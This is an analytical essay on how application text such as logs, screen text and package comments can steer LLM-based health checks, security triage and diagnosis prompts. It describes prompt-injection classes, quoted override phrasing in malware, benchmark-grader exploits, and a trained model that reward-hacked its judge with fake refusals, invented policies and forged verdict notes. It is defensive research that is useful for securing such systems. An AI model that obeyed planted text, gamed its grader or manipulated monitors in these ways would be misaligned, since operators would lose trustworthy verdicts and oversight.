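# Language-model checks and diagnoses built from application text: how a hostile application can steer its own assessment

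## How a language model is asked to judge an application from the application's own text

A semantic check is a prompt that asks a language model to classify the state of a software application from the meaning of its text, with labels such as "ready", "waiting for a login" or "failed". A diagnosis prompt asks a language model why an application failed and often what to do about it. Operators use both where a person would otherwise read a log or look at a screen. Both rely on application text, which can be anything the application produces or passes on, such as log lines, error messages, the words on its screen, comments in its source code or the metadata that ships with it. The language model that answers is the judge, and the label it returns is the verdict.

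A conventional health check tests a condition that a programmer wrote in advance, such as whether a request returns the expected status code or the log contains a fixed string. A semantic check instead asks a language model to judge what the application's text means. This makes the check far more adaptable, but it also puts text from the application into the prompt used to assess it. The application, or anyone who can get words into its output, may therefore be able to steer the check, which means changing the model's answer while the application's actual state stays the same.

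### What fixed rules could not do

Mobile app testing shows most clearly why someone would have a language model judge an application from the application's own text. A crash is easy to detect because the process dies and leaves a record, but a button that opens the wrong page leaves no such record. Testers catch these faults with scripts that tie an expected result to a named element in the app's layout file, and the scripts break when the layout changes. *KuiTest*, by Hu, Zhang and colleagues, describes this problem at Meituan, an e-commerce company whose app serves over 600 million users. When Meituan brought the app to a new operating system, HarmonyOS Next, the layout structure changed and engineers could not reuse the old scripts unchanged.

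More general rules run into a different difficulty because apps do the same thing in different words. One earlier tool recognised "create an item" as a click on a button containing "add", then some typing, then a click on a button containing "submit". Xiao, Huang and Wu (2026) point out in *LDMDroid* that this rule misses a step in a real file manager, where the user must first choose what type of file to create. Ju, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Study of Using Multimodal LLMs for Non-Crash Functional Bug Detection*, collected 71 documented non-crash Android bugs and worked out how many were within the scope of each of six specialised tools. The broadest tool covered 17, the next 11, and the others no more than three each. In one of the bugs, the app displays a renamed photo's new name with a percent code in place of each space, and recognising that as a fault requires knowing what renaming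 is for.

KuiTest asks a language model up to two questions about a button. It first shows the model a screenshot, along with text extracted from it by character recognition, and asks what the button does. KuiTest then presses the button. If the screenshot does not change at all, ordinary code flags the button as dead. Otherwise, KuiTest shows the model the new screen and the earlier prediction and asks whether they conflict.

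Hu and colleagues tried this on 4,664 clickable elements, 150 of which triggered known historical bugs. KuiTest found 129 of the bugs and missed 21 (false negatives). It also raised alarms about 52 elements that worked (false positives). Only 1.2% of the working elements drew an alarm, but they outnumbered the faulty ones by about thirty to one, so more than a quarter of all alarms were wrong. Operators who run a semantic check on a mostly healthy fleet can likewise expect many of the alarms to be false, even with a low false positive rate. Meituan uses the tool in production, and its test engineers estimated that it could replace about 15% of their scripts and manual testing.

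Ju and colleagues' system, running on GPT-4o, did much worse. It correctly described 49% of the 71 bugs and raised false alarms on 59% of bug-free test runs. The false alarm rate is not directly comparable with Meituan's, because the bug-free runs were the buggy ones with the last step cut off. A prompt that used only the text of the screens found 42% of the bugs and raised false alarms on 29% of the bug-free runs. That false alarm rate rose to 93% when the researchers deleted the prompt's list of rules (hints about what to ignore, drawn from earlier false alarms), so accuracy depends a good deal on the operator's wording.

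Newer models still miss many defects. *GUITestScape* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested current systems on 508 defects in 61 Android apps. GPT-6 Astra alone detected 45.27% of them, and the best system, Claude Opus 5.5 working inside a coding agent, detected 57.02%. On average, coding agents reached the right place in 93.72% of cases but recognised the defect in 51.36%, so most failures were in recognition rather than navigation. Much of the difficulty is that correct behaviour depends on the app. A feedback form that sends the user back to the home screen may be working as intended or may be broken. A model without a specification has to infer the correct behaviour from other sources, and the application's own text is the most readily available.

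Security teams turned to language models because of the volume of alerts. A security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks, often receives tens of thousands of alerts a day, few of them genuine, according to *CORTEX* (2025). Detection rules cause many of the false alerts. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes "benign triggers", where a rule correctly matches a suspicious pattern but the activity is legitimate in that workplace. Narrower rules would miss attacks. The language model examines the context and either escalates the alert to a person or dismisses it, and a dismissed alert may not be reviewed again.

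The most important measure here is the false negative rate, the share of real attacks that the judge dismisses. Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded company logs containing 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack, and ran GPT-4.1 under five common prompting methods. Every method dismissed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. The model began with only the alert and had to search the logs for the rest, and it tended to treat an empty search as evidence that the alert was harmless. Under one method it dismissed 98.6% of attacks when its searches returned nothing and 30.3% when they returned something. The researchers then had the same model challenge each proposed decision in a separate context, where it could not see the private reasoning behind that decision. This redesign cut the misses to 3.1%, so language models can do better than the common prompting methods suggest. Overall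 accuracy can hide this kind of error. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports 97.1% accuracy for GPT-5 on a set of 35 alerts. Only five of those were real attacks, and the model's single mistake was to miss one of them, a false negative rate of 20%.

Fixed rules come closest to being enough in package scanning. Developers download ready-made code from public registries such as npm, the JavaScript registry, and some of it is malicious. In *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain that the same call can run a harmless build script or open a remote shell for an intruder, so a rule can detect what a package is able to do but not its purpose. On their benchmark of 13,708 packages, the best conventional tool, GuardDog, still reached an F1 score of 93.32%, compared with 95.98% for IntelGuard, the best tool built on a language model. F1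 combines precision, the share of alarms that are right, with recall, the share of malicious packages found.

According to *MOLOT System Card* (2026), a third scanner's creators reported 99% precision and an F1 of 97% on 5,115 npm packages. When Guo and colleagues rebuilt the scanner and ran it on the same model as IntelGuard, its recall was 49 points lower than IntelGuard's. They attribute the gap to IntelGuard first retrieving known malware for comparison, whereas the older scanner has the model judge the code by itself. Apart from ordinary error, scanners also face attackers who have begun to tailor package text to them.

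A diagnosis prompt asks a model to find the cause of an outage. In a large cloud service, one failure can cascade through many components, and *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) notes that the volume of monitoring data can overwhelm both automated tools and human operators. Much of the useful context is in prose that metric thresholds cannot take into account. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, mention work orders, manuals, commit messages and handover notes. In *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), the model receives only the title and a summary of an incident report from a provider such as Azure or GitHub, and predicts the root cause and the mitigation. Another model, GPT-4.1, writes the summary, so its output determines which parts of the report the diagnosing model sees.

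### A running example

In this hypothetical example, an operator runs a supervisor, a small program that starts applications other people wrote. The supervisor starts a photo-backup application, waits half a minute, and then has to determine whether the application is usable. Applications share no signal for this. One prints "ready", another prints a port number, and a third shows a login form and logs nothing. The operator therefore uses a semantic check with three permitted labels: READY, NEEDS_LOGIN and FAILED. The supervisor goes through five steps.

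1. **Collection.** The supervisor takes the application's last 40 log lines and the text currently on its screen. The limit keeps the prompt short. It also lets whoever writes the most lines decide which older ones drop out of view.
2. **Prompt assembly.** The supervisor inserts this text into a template. The template describes the task, defines the three labels and asks for exactly one of them.
3. **Model call.** The supervisor sends the finished prompt to the judge, which returns a short piece of text.
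4. **Parsing.** Ordinary code looks for one of the three labels in the answer and turns it into a value that the rest of the program can act on.
5. **Action.** On READY, the supervisor opens the application to users. On NEEDS_LOGIN, it brings the login window to the front and asks the user to sign in. On FAILED, it sends a diagnosis prompt with the same application text and asks for the cause and a remedy.

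The prompts in Ju and colleagues' Android study had much the same structure. They contained a question, a set of rules, the recorded actions and screen text, and an output format of yes or no, with a reason if yes.

Who can write into such a prompt depends on the part.

| Part of the prompt | Who writes it | Can an outsider add words to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Task, label definitions, answer format | The operator | No |
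| Application name and description | The application's developer | Normally not |
| Fixed wording of log lines | The application's developer | No |
| Values inside log lines: usernames, addresses, requested paths | Whoever sent them; the application copies them | Yes |
| Screen text | The developer, plus any content the application displays | Sometimes, for example through a shared file's name |
| The first verdict (diagnosis prompt only) | The judge | Only by steering the first prompt |

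### Two attackers

The first attacker is a hostile application. Its developer controls all the text that the supervisor collects and decides what to leave out. The application can print a clean startup sequence while doing something else, and it can omit errors. It can also show one screen during the first half-minute and another afterwards. The developer might want a READY verdict so that the supervisor leaves the application running. The developer might equally want NEEDS_LOGIN, because in this example that verdict makes the supervisor itself ask the user to sign in, and the password goes to the application.

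The other attacker is an outsider who writes into an honest application's logs. When someone tries to log in under a nonsense username, for example, the server records that username. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), a study of attacks on log triage, lists log fields that an outsider can fill, including the login name, the requested web address, the domain lookup and the browser's identification string. In *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) call cloud providers' records "partly adversary authored" because the provider copies file names and browser strings that a client chose. They divide the fields into those the provider derives and those the client supplies.

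This division helps an operator only against the outsider, because a hostile application has no trustworthy fields. The outsider can only insert text into a line that is otherwise honest, often in a field of limited length, with true log lines around it. They cannot delete those lines, though in the running example 40 malformed requests would push all of them out of the window. An outsider may also want a healthy service to receive a verdict of FAILED so that the supervisor takes it down, which is the opposite of the result the hostile application's developer wants.

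These aims correspond to the two kinds of error. The supervisor's check looks for trouble, so FAILED counts as a positive. FAILED for a working application is a false positive, and READY for a broken one is a false negative. The accuracy figures above for app testing and alert triage come from tests in which nobody planted text to influence the judge. They measure how often a judge errs by accident, but an attacker can look for the inputs on which it errs.

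### The verdict as a function

The whole procedure from assembly to parsing can be written as

v = f(T, x)

where v is the verdict, T is the operator's template and x is the application text. The application's true condition, call it s, does not appear on the right-hand side. The operator wants v to match s, but the judge learns about s only through x. Steering means replacing x with some x′ such that f(T, x′) differs from f(T, x) while s stays the same.

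There are two main ways to build such an x′. Indirect prompt injection puts instructions into material that a model is given to process, rather than into the user's prompt. In the running example, it would be a log line containing an instruction for the judge to return a particular label. False evidence misstates the facts without including any instructions, such as a log line recording a successful connection that never took place. A filter that looks for instructions would not detect that line.

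The notation simplifies the process in two ways. Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same T and x can give different verdicts. In the Android study, the text-only prompt caught 38 bugs at least once in three attempts, but missed 22 of those on at least one attempt. The function can also change even if the operator changes nothing, because the provider may replace or adjust the model behind it. Ju and colleagues measured a 43.7% detection rate for one prompt on GPT-4 in May 2024, and 1% in July with the same prompt and settings.

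T and x are separate in the formula and separate in the supervisor's code, but the model does not receive them separately. Software first cuts the assembled prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each into a number. If the template comes to m tokens and the application text to n, the model receives a single sequence and computes

P(next token | t₁, …, tₘ, x₁, …, xₙ)

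that is, the probability of each possible next token given everything before it. (Templates often continue after the inserted text, which changes the order and nothing else.) Compare a database, where a program can send the command and a customer's name through separate channels, so that the name never runs as a command whatever it contains. A prompt has no second channel. An operator can put tags or quotation marks around the application text, but those are tokens too. Chat interfaces add special markers that set the operator's instructions apart from other material, and training teaches models to give the marked instructions more weight. That is a learned tendency, and models can fail to follow it.

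An operator cannot remove the application text's influence on the answer, because a check that ignored the text would be useless. The operator wants the judge to respond to what the text reveals about the application and disregard anything in it that is meant for the judge, but the same tokens may carry both.

### Changing a verdict and running a tool

The supervisor's judge has no tools, so it cannot restart a process or open a file. Whatever the application text contains, the parser passes on one of three labels. A successful attack produces the wrong label, and the harm comes from what the operator's own code does in response.

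An agent here is a language model that can call tools, for instance to query a log store or run a shell command. Its output selects the tool and fills in the arguments, so application text that steers an agent can cause actions that the operator never listed. Bilal and colleagues separate read-only tools from tools that can change a system, and they require every change to pass checks outside the model. Manivannan and Alharthi identify two kinds of harm in their own setting: a report that repeats the attacker's account of events as fact, and an agent that issues tool calls outside its assigned investigation. *LogJack* (2026), which tests agents that debug cloud systems from logs, counts cases where an agent runs a planted command word for word separately from cases where the planted text only shifts its behaviour.

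The diagnosis prompt falls between the two. Its answer is free text rather than one of three labels, but it has no effect until a person or program acts on it. If an engineer reads the proposed remedy first, they may catch the bad advice in a steered diagnosis. If the supervisor passes the remedy straight to an automated repair program, the application's text can influence what that program does.

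## How application text changes the verdict

Application text can steer a judge by telling it what to answer or by misreporting what the application has done. Researchers have concentrated on such instructions. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) sorts them by how the attacker builds the text. Its taxonomy, PIAtlas, holds the attacker's request fixed and covers what else could be changed to make a model comply. In the running example, the request is a READY verdict for a photo-backup application that does not deserve one.

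Damianakis and Psounis describe six decisions a model makes about an instruction in its context. The model reads the text, attributes it to a source, ranks the instruction against those it already has, weighs the reasons for complying, judges the request within a situation and chooses the form of its reply. Each decision depends on a different part of the text, and each part allows one class of attack. The scheme is a simplified account of models' behavior and does not describe their internal workings.

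| PIAtlas class | Property of the model it relies on | Possible form in the photo-backup log |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | Training to follow instructions; weak separation of instructions from data | A login name that orders the reader to answer READY |
| Structural spoofing | Training to give weight to the tags and layout of a conversation | A line formatted like the end of the log, then an apparent message from the operator |
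| Obfuscation | Ability to read encoded, translated or reworded text that filters miss | The same order in another language or in code |
| Social engineering | Responses to social pressure learned from human writing; trained helpfulness | A sentence stating that the operator's security team has approved the application |
| Scenario framing | Ability to play roles; behaviour tied to the situation described | A notice of a maintenance mode in which every application counts as READY |
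| Output coercion | Trained answer formats; tendency to continue a reply once begun | A demand that the answer open with READY and contain no warning |

A single attack often combines several classes. Damianakis and Psounis collected 444,498 distinct attack instructions from twenty public datasets and had a language model label 8,663 templates. Among the templates from benchmarks, 99% manipulated the instruction itself, 35% imitated a trusted structure, 29% used social engineering and 5% used obfuscation. In a competition where people attacked a defended email assistant and could adjust their text after each failure, the shares rose to 76% for imitating a trusted structure, 67% for social engineering and 69% for obfuscation. These shares measure how often attackers used each class, not how often it worked. Still, an operator who tests a judge only with plain orders has not tested it against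 the text that a persistent attacker is likely to send.

### Orders and claims of authority

The simplest attack on the supervisor is a login name containing an instruction for the judge to answer READY. The supervisor quotes the log, including the login name, inside a user message, and model vendors' guidance gives no authority to text quoted there. A model that always followed this guidance would treat the instruction as part of an odd login name, but models do not follow it reliably.

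Malware authors have tried giving the model direct orders. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a Windows program, named Skynet by its author, that someone uploaded anonymously to VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning site, in early June 2025. The program tested whether it was running on an analyst's virtual machine, tried to read the victim's SSH key and set up a proxy on the Tor anonymity network. It seemed unfinished, because it only printed the stolen data. Its code also included English text instructing the reader to forget all earlier instructions, act as a calculator and reply with a phrase declaring the program clean. Under the PIAtlas rules, this combines instruction manipulation, scenario framing and output coercion. Check Point Research gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both ignored the order and continued the analysis.

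An attacker can also supply a reason to comply. For example, the attacker might write in a log line that the operator's staff have already reviewed the application and want it marked READY. The judge cannot check who wrote the line. At best, it can detect that a message from staff does not belong in a login field. PIAtlas classifies a claim of authority in ordinary prose as social engineering because it changes the reason for obeying but not the format.

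The npm package eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2, which posed as an extension of a popular tool for checking JavaScript code, combined an order with a reassurance. Koi, a company that sells software-risk scanning, found a text string in version 1.2.1 that no other part of the program used. The string contained an order for the reader to forget what it knew, followed by a claim that the code was legitimate and had passed tests in an internal sandbox. When installed, the package collected the machine's environment variables, which can include passwords and access keys, and sent them to the attacker.

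Koi had trained its scanner to look for text aimed at AI tools, so the scanner flagged the planted reassurance. This helped expose version 1.2.1, which vulnerability databases did not list, although they had listed an earlier version as malicious since February 2024. npm had left every version available. Healthy software has little reason to contain text addressed to its assessor, so such text counts against an application if the judge, or a filter in front of it, recognises it. Koi does not know whether the reassurance ever fooled another scanner.

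These cases show that some people who write malware now expect a language model to read it, but they are poor evidence of how well steering works in general. Check Point Research tried one clumsy passage on two models in one set-up, and thought the passage was probably never close to working. The cases that come to light are also likely to be the crude ones, because a scanner for manipulative text cannot report manipulation it does not recognise, and nobody has a reason to investigate a package that passes as clean.

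An attacker can also fail many times before succeeding. In two public competitions whose entries Damianakis and Psounis collected, about 2% of the distinct attempts achieved their aim. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have an 87% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and some competitors were far better than others, so the 87% figure is only an illustration. The developer of a hostile application can test text in private against the same public model that the operator uses, and ship only the text that worked.

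### Imitating the prompt or an earlier verdict

If one log line looks like the end of the log and the next looks like a new instruction from the operator, the model may treat the second line as part of the prompt template. The attacker does not need the template's exact wording, because many templates have a similar layout. Logs already contain many brackets, timestamps and machine-readable fields, so an imitated marker can look like ordinary output.

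A hostile application can include text that imitates the operator's definitions and changes what a label means, without ordering the judge to choose that label. For example, the text might define READY as any application that has opened a window. The judge could then apply this false definition correctly and return the wrong verdict.

Another version imitates an earlier judgement. A log line might look like an earlier semantic check's READY result, or like the opening of the judge's own reply. PIAtlas separates text that fakes what the model has already said (structural spoofing) from text that dictates what it should say next (output coercion). The diagnosis prompt is especially exposed to a faked verdict because it already contains a real one from the first prompt, and a second one in the application text would not look out of place.

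WebArena, a benchmark that tests how well AI agents carry out tasks on websites, had the same weakness as the supervisor. For some tasks, it uses a language model to judge whether the agent's final answer is acceptable. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* that the grading code pasted the agent's answer into the grader's prompt without marking where the answer began or ended and without escaping its contents. An agent could therefore steer the grader by writing an answer that looked like guidance to it, and a single steered reply would decide the result of the whole task.

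Wang and colleagues found the flaw with BenchJack, an auditing tool that examines a benchmark's code and then builds a working exploit. BenchJack reached a near-perfect score on WebArena without solving any tasks, mainly because it could access the reference answers and the text matching was too loose. The score therefore does not measure how well the judge resisted steering. Wang and colleagues rated prompt injection of judges among the less severe of the eight kinds of flaw they looked for. Even a grader with no protection in its prompt may not follow instructions in the text it reads, depending on the model.

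### False evidence

A hostile photo-backup application can steer the verdict without addressing the judge. It prints that it has connected to its server, found 212 photographs and uploaded them, when it has done none of this. PIAtlas has no class for these lines because they contain no instruction. The judge correctly treats the false statements as data, so the attack does not exploit a confusion between instructions and data.

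False evidence in a log is harder to train a model against than instructions are. A model can learn to disregard instructions because legitimate applications seldom print them. It still has to consider reports of successful connections, since legitimate applications print those too and they are often the best available sign that an application is ready.

The reassurance in the npm package falls between the two. It was a factual claim, that the code had passed its tests, but it was written to a reader deciding whether to trust the package. A forged test log would have contained the same claim in the format of real test output, with no message to the reader.

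False evidence also works on graders that use no language model, if the agent can write the records they rely on. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems from real projects. Its grader tests the agent's code in a container that holds the files the agent created. Wang and colleagues describe a nine-line configuration file that the test software loads automatically. The file changes every reported result to a pass, so the grader marks the problem as solved. In another benchmark, FrontierSWE, the agent could write to the folder where the grading system later looked up the agent's score.

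After one round of patches, the original exploits almost stopped working, but BenchJack found new ones on several benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. Wang and colleagues attribute this to designs in which the agent and the grader share an environment, a flaw that patching the grading code cannot fix. On four benchmarks that separated the two better, repeated rounds of auditing and repair brought the share of exploitable tasks below 10%.

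An application can also mislead by omission. If it never logs its errors, the judge may take their absence as a good sign, as GPT-4.1 tended to do with empty searches in the alert-triage tests. False measurements, such as invented response times, can mislead a diagnosis too.

### Attacks on language models that grade other systems

Much of the evidence on attacks against judges comes from models that grade other models' answers. In 2024 an attack called JudgeDeceiver replaced hand-written text with an automatic search. The judge in this setting chooses the best of several answers, and the attacker controls one of them. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, explain that the search adjusts a string of tokens to reduce a weighted sum of three penalties:

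L = L₁ + αL₂ + βL₃

L₁ is lower when the judge is more likely to declare the attacker's answer the winner. L₂ is lower when this is true wherever the answer appears in the list, and L₃ is lower when the string looks more like normal language. The weights α and β balance the three terms. The attacker does not know the rival answers, so the search uses invented ones.

According to Al Masoud and colleagues, the JudgeDeceiver attack succeeded between 89% and 99% of the time on four openly available models, while the best hand-written attack reached about 40%. Strings optimised on Llama-3-8B, a small open model, also worked 88% of the time on Claude 3 Sonnet and 79% of the time on GPT-4. Those models are now old and the results are best read as history, but at the time they suggested that a determined attacker would need an optimiser and a copy of some model's weights.

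Later tests pointed the other way. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, compared eight simple attacks with seven that search for effective text. They added the attacks to deliberately poor translations and asked four judges to score the results. The most effective attack, with all four judges and on all three measures, was a fixed template that combined several known tricks, including an instruction to ignore the context and a false sign that the task was complete. The second most effective simple attack was a template of fake reasoning, which resembles the imitated verdict in the running example. Attacks that need access to a model's internals transferred poorly to other models.

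Li and colleagues did not include JudgeDeceiver among their seven and gave each search a fixed budget, so their results do not refute the earlier ones. But they mean an attacker may not need much expertise to steer an unprotected judge. Search still helped against PAI-Judge, a protected commercial grading service from Alibaba. Simple attacks had little effect on it, but optimised text followed by a long suffix raised its scores. Al Masoud and colleagues put the rise at roughly 1.5 to more than 6.

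The combined template's headline success rate of 94.55% is easy to misread because it counts every case in which the poor translation's score rose by more than a change in its quality could explain, however small the rise. When the judge had to choose between the poor translation and a good reference, it failed to choose the reference in 51.06% of trials. The caption calls these results "projected", which is a reason not to rely on the decimals. A semantic check returns a label, so the operator needs to know how often the label changes, not only how often the score rises.

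Results also varied with the task and the model. When judges chose between two answers, the average failure rate across three attacks was about 28% to 31% in logic, mathematics and factual knowledge, where right and wrong are clear, and rose to 74% in summaries of computer code. On mathematics alone, it was 6.8% with one small model as the judge and 60% with another. Li and colleagues found no consistent advantage for models built to reason at length. An operator therefore cannot apply a hijack rate from one judge and task to another. Nobody in these studies asked a judge whether an application was ready.

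Some text can steer a judge without giving an order or stating a false fact. Al Masoud and colleagues describe research in which a single punctuation mark, or a stock phrase that typically opens a worked solution, led judges to accept an empty answer as correct in up to 80–90% of cases. The researchers attributed this to the judges' tendency to solve the problem themselves instead of checking the answer. A semantic check might have a similar weakness if a familiar start-up banner were enough to produce READY, but this has not been tested.

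### Steering text that no attacker wrote

A model can learn to produce steering text when its training rewards a judge's approval. Liu, Yu and colleagues showed this in an experiment reported in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). A large model, gpt-oss-120b, scored a collection of answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores. They then used the smaller judges to train other models by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. Finally, the large model scored the answers these other models had learned to write.

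When the smaller judge scored without reasoning first, the trained models earned nearly perfect scores from it, but the large model eventually gave them lower scores. The trained models had learned to exploit errors that the smaller judge made and the large model did not. When the smaller judge reasoned before scoring, the large model's scores rose too, which at first looked like real improvement. The scores climbed slowly for roughly 700 to 1,000 training steps and then rose sharply.

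The researchers read more than 100 answers from one of these models, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, and found the same routine throughout. The model refused the user's request, cited a policy against it and printed a marker to signal that its answer was over. It then added a note praising the refusal as correct and invented a policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for. In the terms used above, the marker imitates the prompt's structure, the note imitates a verdict and the policy is false evidence. Nobody had written these tricks for the model; training had favoured them because they scored well.

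The judge's prompt already contained rules against such tricks because the researchers had seen similar ones in early trials. They rewrote the prompt several times to target this routine, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it. The routine also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had no part in the training. When GPT-4.1 compared pairs of answers on the creative-writing portion of a public benchmark, the small model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder general prompts. Two other starting models did not reach the same level, so training against a judge does not always have this result.

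In a second experiment, the judge compared pairs of answers, and the model used another trick. It expanded the user's request with requirements that its own answer met, which is similar to redefining READY inside the log. GPT-4.1 tended to treat the added requirements as the user's own and marked down the rival answer for missing them.

Software developers could apply a weaker version of the same pressure without meaning to. If a team or its coding agent rewrites an application's start-up messages until the operator's check returns READY, it keeps whatever wording passes, and some of that wording may pass for reasons unrelated to the application's health. We don't know whether a few dozen attempts are enough to produce text that steers the verdict, and the models that Liu and colleagues trained went through far more.

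### Why a perfect imitation passes

Better training may make judges less likely to follow instructions in a log, but it cannot help against an application that prints exactly what a healthy one would print. This is because the verdict in the earlier formula, v = f(T, x), depends only on the template T and the application text x.

1. For any given text x, let a(x) be the probability that the judge returns READY. This allows for the randomness in the model's output.
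2. A healthy application does not print the same text every time. Let P_H(x) be the probability that it prints x. Its overall chance of a READY verdict is the average of a(x) over everything it might print, A_H = Σ P_H(x) a(x).
3. A hostile application prints x with probability P_M(x), so its overall chance is A_M = Σ P_M(x) a(x).
4. If the hostile application imitates the healthy one exactly, P_M(x) = P_H(x) for every x. The two sums are then identical, and A_M = A_H.

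A judge that accepts 97% of healthy applications therefore accepts 97% of perfect imitators. The operator can make the judge stricter, but it will still reject healthy applications at the same rate as perfect imitators. A more intelligent model would face the same limit, as would a human expert who saw only the same 40 lines.

Rewriting the text before the judge reads it does not help. Suppose the supervisor deletes suspicious phrases, translates the log or summarizes it, and call this step g. The judge now returns READY with probability a(g(x)), which still depends only on x. Since the two applications print the same texts equally often, the average probability of READY is still the same for both. Adding a second model that reads the same text fails for the same reason. A digital signature does not help either, because it would prove only that the hostile application wrote the log. Li and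 colleagues make the same point about attacks hidden in submitted work, where the submission really does come from its author.

Text from a perfect imitator also gives the operator no reason to become more or less suspicious. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an application is hostile after reading x equal the prior odds multiplied by P_M(x)/P_H(x), and for a perfect imitator that ratio is 1. An operator who put the chance of hostility at one in 50 should keep that estimate after reading a flawless log.

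Imitation does not have to be perfect. Suppose the hostile application prints what a healthy one would print except in a share δ of its runs, when it gives itself away somehow. Let A_Q be its chance of acceptance in those runs. Then

A_M = (1 − δ)A_H + δA_Q

and the difference, A_H − A_M, equals δ(A_H − A_Q), which cannot exceed δ. With a slip in 5% of runs and a judge that accepts 97% of healthy applications, the imitator still passes at least 92% of the time, even if the judge catches every slip.

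Meeting this standard often takes little effort. The developer of the photo-backup application can build an honest version, record its start-up log and have the hostile version replay that log with fresh timestamps. The argument no longer applies once the operator uses independent evidence, such as a probe from another machine, because the verdict then depends on something besides x.

It also applies differently to source code. Anyone can copy a log, which only reports what a program did, but a program's complete source code is the thing being assessed. A package with exactly the same code as a harmless one, running in the same surroundings, would also be harmless. The npm package's author had copied the README, the page that describes a package, from the genuine plugin, so a judge that saw only the README could not have told them apart. But the code that collected and sent the environment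 variables had to be somewhere in the package for the theft to happen. A judge that reads the source can find such code, though it may still miss it or obey a comment placed beside it.

### When the attacker controls only some fields

Everything so far assumes an attacker who controls the whole text. An outsider who can write only into certain fields of an honest application's log is in a weaker position. The text then consists of u, the parts the outsider can write, and w, the rest. Suppose the photo-backup application has run out of disk space and the outsider wants the supervisor to open it to users anyway. The outsider can put anything into a login name, but the application still logs the failed write in w. A healthy application would not have logged that line, so the two conditions produce different text whatever the outsider writes in u, and step 4 of the argument fails.

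A judge can then tell the two apart, but nothing guarantees that it will. It reads u and w together, and an instruction in the login name may outweigh the error two lines below. The operator can get a guarantee only by withholding u. If the judge sees only w, its chance of returning READY depends only on w, and the login name cannot change it. Suppose such a check accepts 97% of healthy applications and 10% of broken ones. An outsider who can influence only u cannot change those rates. Removing text therefore works here, although it did not help against the perfect imitator.

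When the operator removes u from a prompt, the prompt also loses any useful information u contained. Login names seldom bear on whether an application is ready, but a requested web address may be the only clue to why it keeps crashing. Removing these fields therefore takes more useful information from a diagnosis prompt than from a semantic check.

The protection also depends on the outsider being unable to change what w contains. If the application copies line breaks from a login name into its log, the outsider can create lines that look like the application's own, so false evidence that belongs in u appears in w. A burst of failed logins can also push the disk error out of the 40-line window. And some faults leave no trace in w, so the judge can't use the trustworthy fields to tell a broken application from a healthy one. An outsider who can fill in the other fields convincingly can then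 mislead the judge as effectively as the hostile application's own developer.

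## How a wrong diagnosis leads to a wrong repair

A diagnosis can propose a remedy in free text, so anyone who steers it can influence repair choices, such as which software version to install or which security setting to switch off. Steering a semantic check can only trigger a response the operator has already programmed.

Suppose an outsider makes a series of failed logins to the photo-backup application, each time using the username field to blame the failures on the latest server version and recommend an older one, which has a known security hole. The application copies the usernames into its log, and the supervisor copies the log into its prompts. The semantic check returns FAILED, and the model then answers the diagnosis prompt with the outsider's explanation and remedy. The effect depends on where the supervisor sends that answer.

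### Where the diagnosis goes

An operator may read a diagnosis before deciding what to do, but a diagnosis steered by an attacker can look well researched. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) found that agents often added true details to a false cause. One agent looked up the exact version of the web server, which the planted text did not contain, and cited it to support the attacker's explanation. The researchers argue that such details help a bad repair get past a human reviewer, although they did not test this on reviewers.

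The supervisor may instead file the diagnosis as a ticket, which presents the outsider's explanation under the supervisor's name, without the log line it came from. The name matters because some tools decide what to trust by checking who wrote it. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that coding agents generally check who posted a comment on a software issue before running a command from it. The researchers got past this check in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI with a comment containing a fake second comment that appeared to come from a project maintainer. An outsider who steers the supervisor's diagnosis would not need to forge an author, because the supervisor did write the ticket.

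A stored diagnosis can also become part of a later prompt, for example when a repair fails and the supervisor includes the first diagnosis when it asks again. A steered log summary can spread a false cause in the same way. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) cites an analysis of 48,000 simulated diagnostic runs, in which agents that formed an early theory or adopted a hint from the prompt rarely gave it up, even when later tool results contradicted it. The paper's own system uses several model-based analysts to diagnose faults in autonomous heavy vehicles, and it shows the human reporter's suspected cause to only one of them.

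Agents settle on early explanations even without an attacker. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) describes an agent that often left some files unread and tended to choose the first anomaly it found. In an example from *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), a disk fault on a storage machine slowed a whole system, but the agent blamed an advertising service that was always noisy. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) describes agents that produced misleading evidence themselves when they tested a connection on the wrong port and treated the genuine connection failure as a symptom of the outage. An attacker can exploit the tendency to settle early by planting an explanation where the agent is likely to look early.

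Good records make a wrong diagnosis easier to trace. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that divides diagnosis into four logged stages, so that an operator can find the stage that went wrong and rerun the work from there.

A wrong diagnosis leads most directly to a wrong repair when an automated repair program runs commands based on it. The program may install the vulnerable version before anyone has read the diagnosis. If the program is an agent that turns plain-language recommendations into commands, the outsider does not need to know the right command.

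### A false cause planted through failed requests

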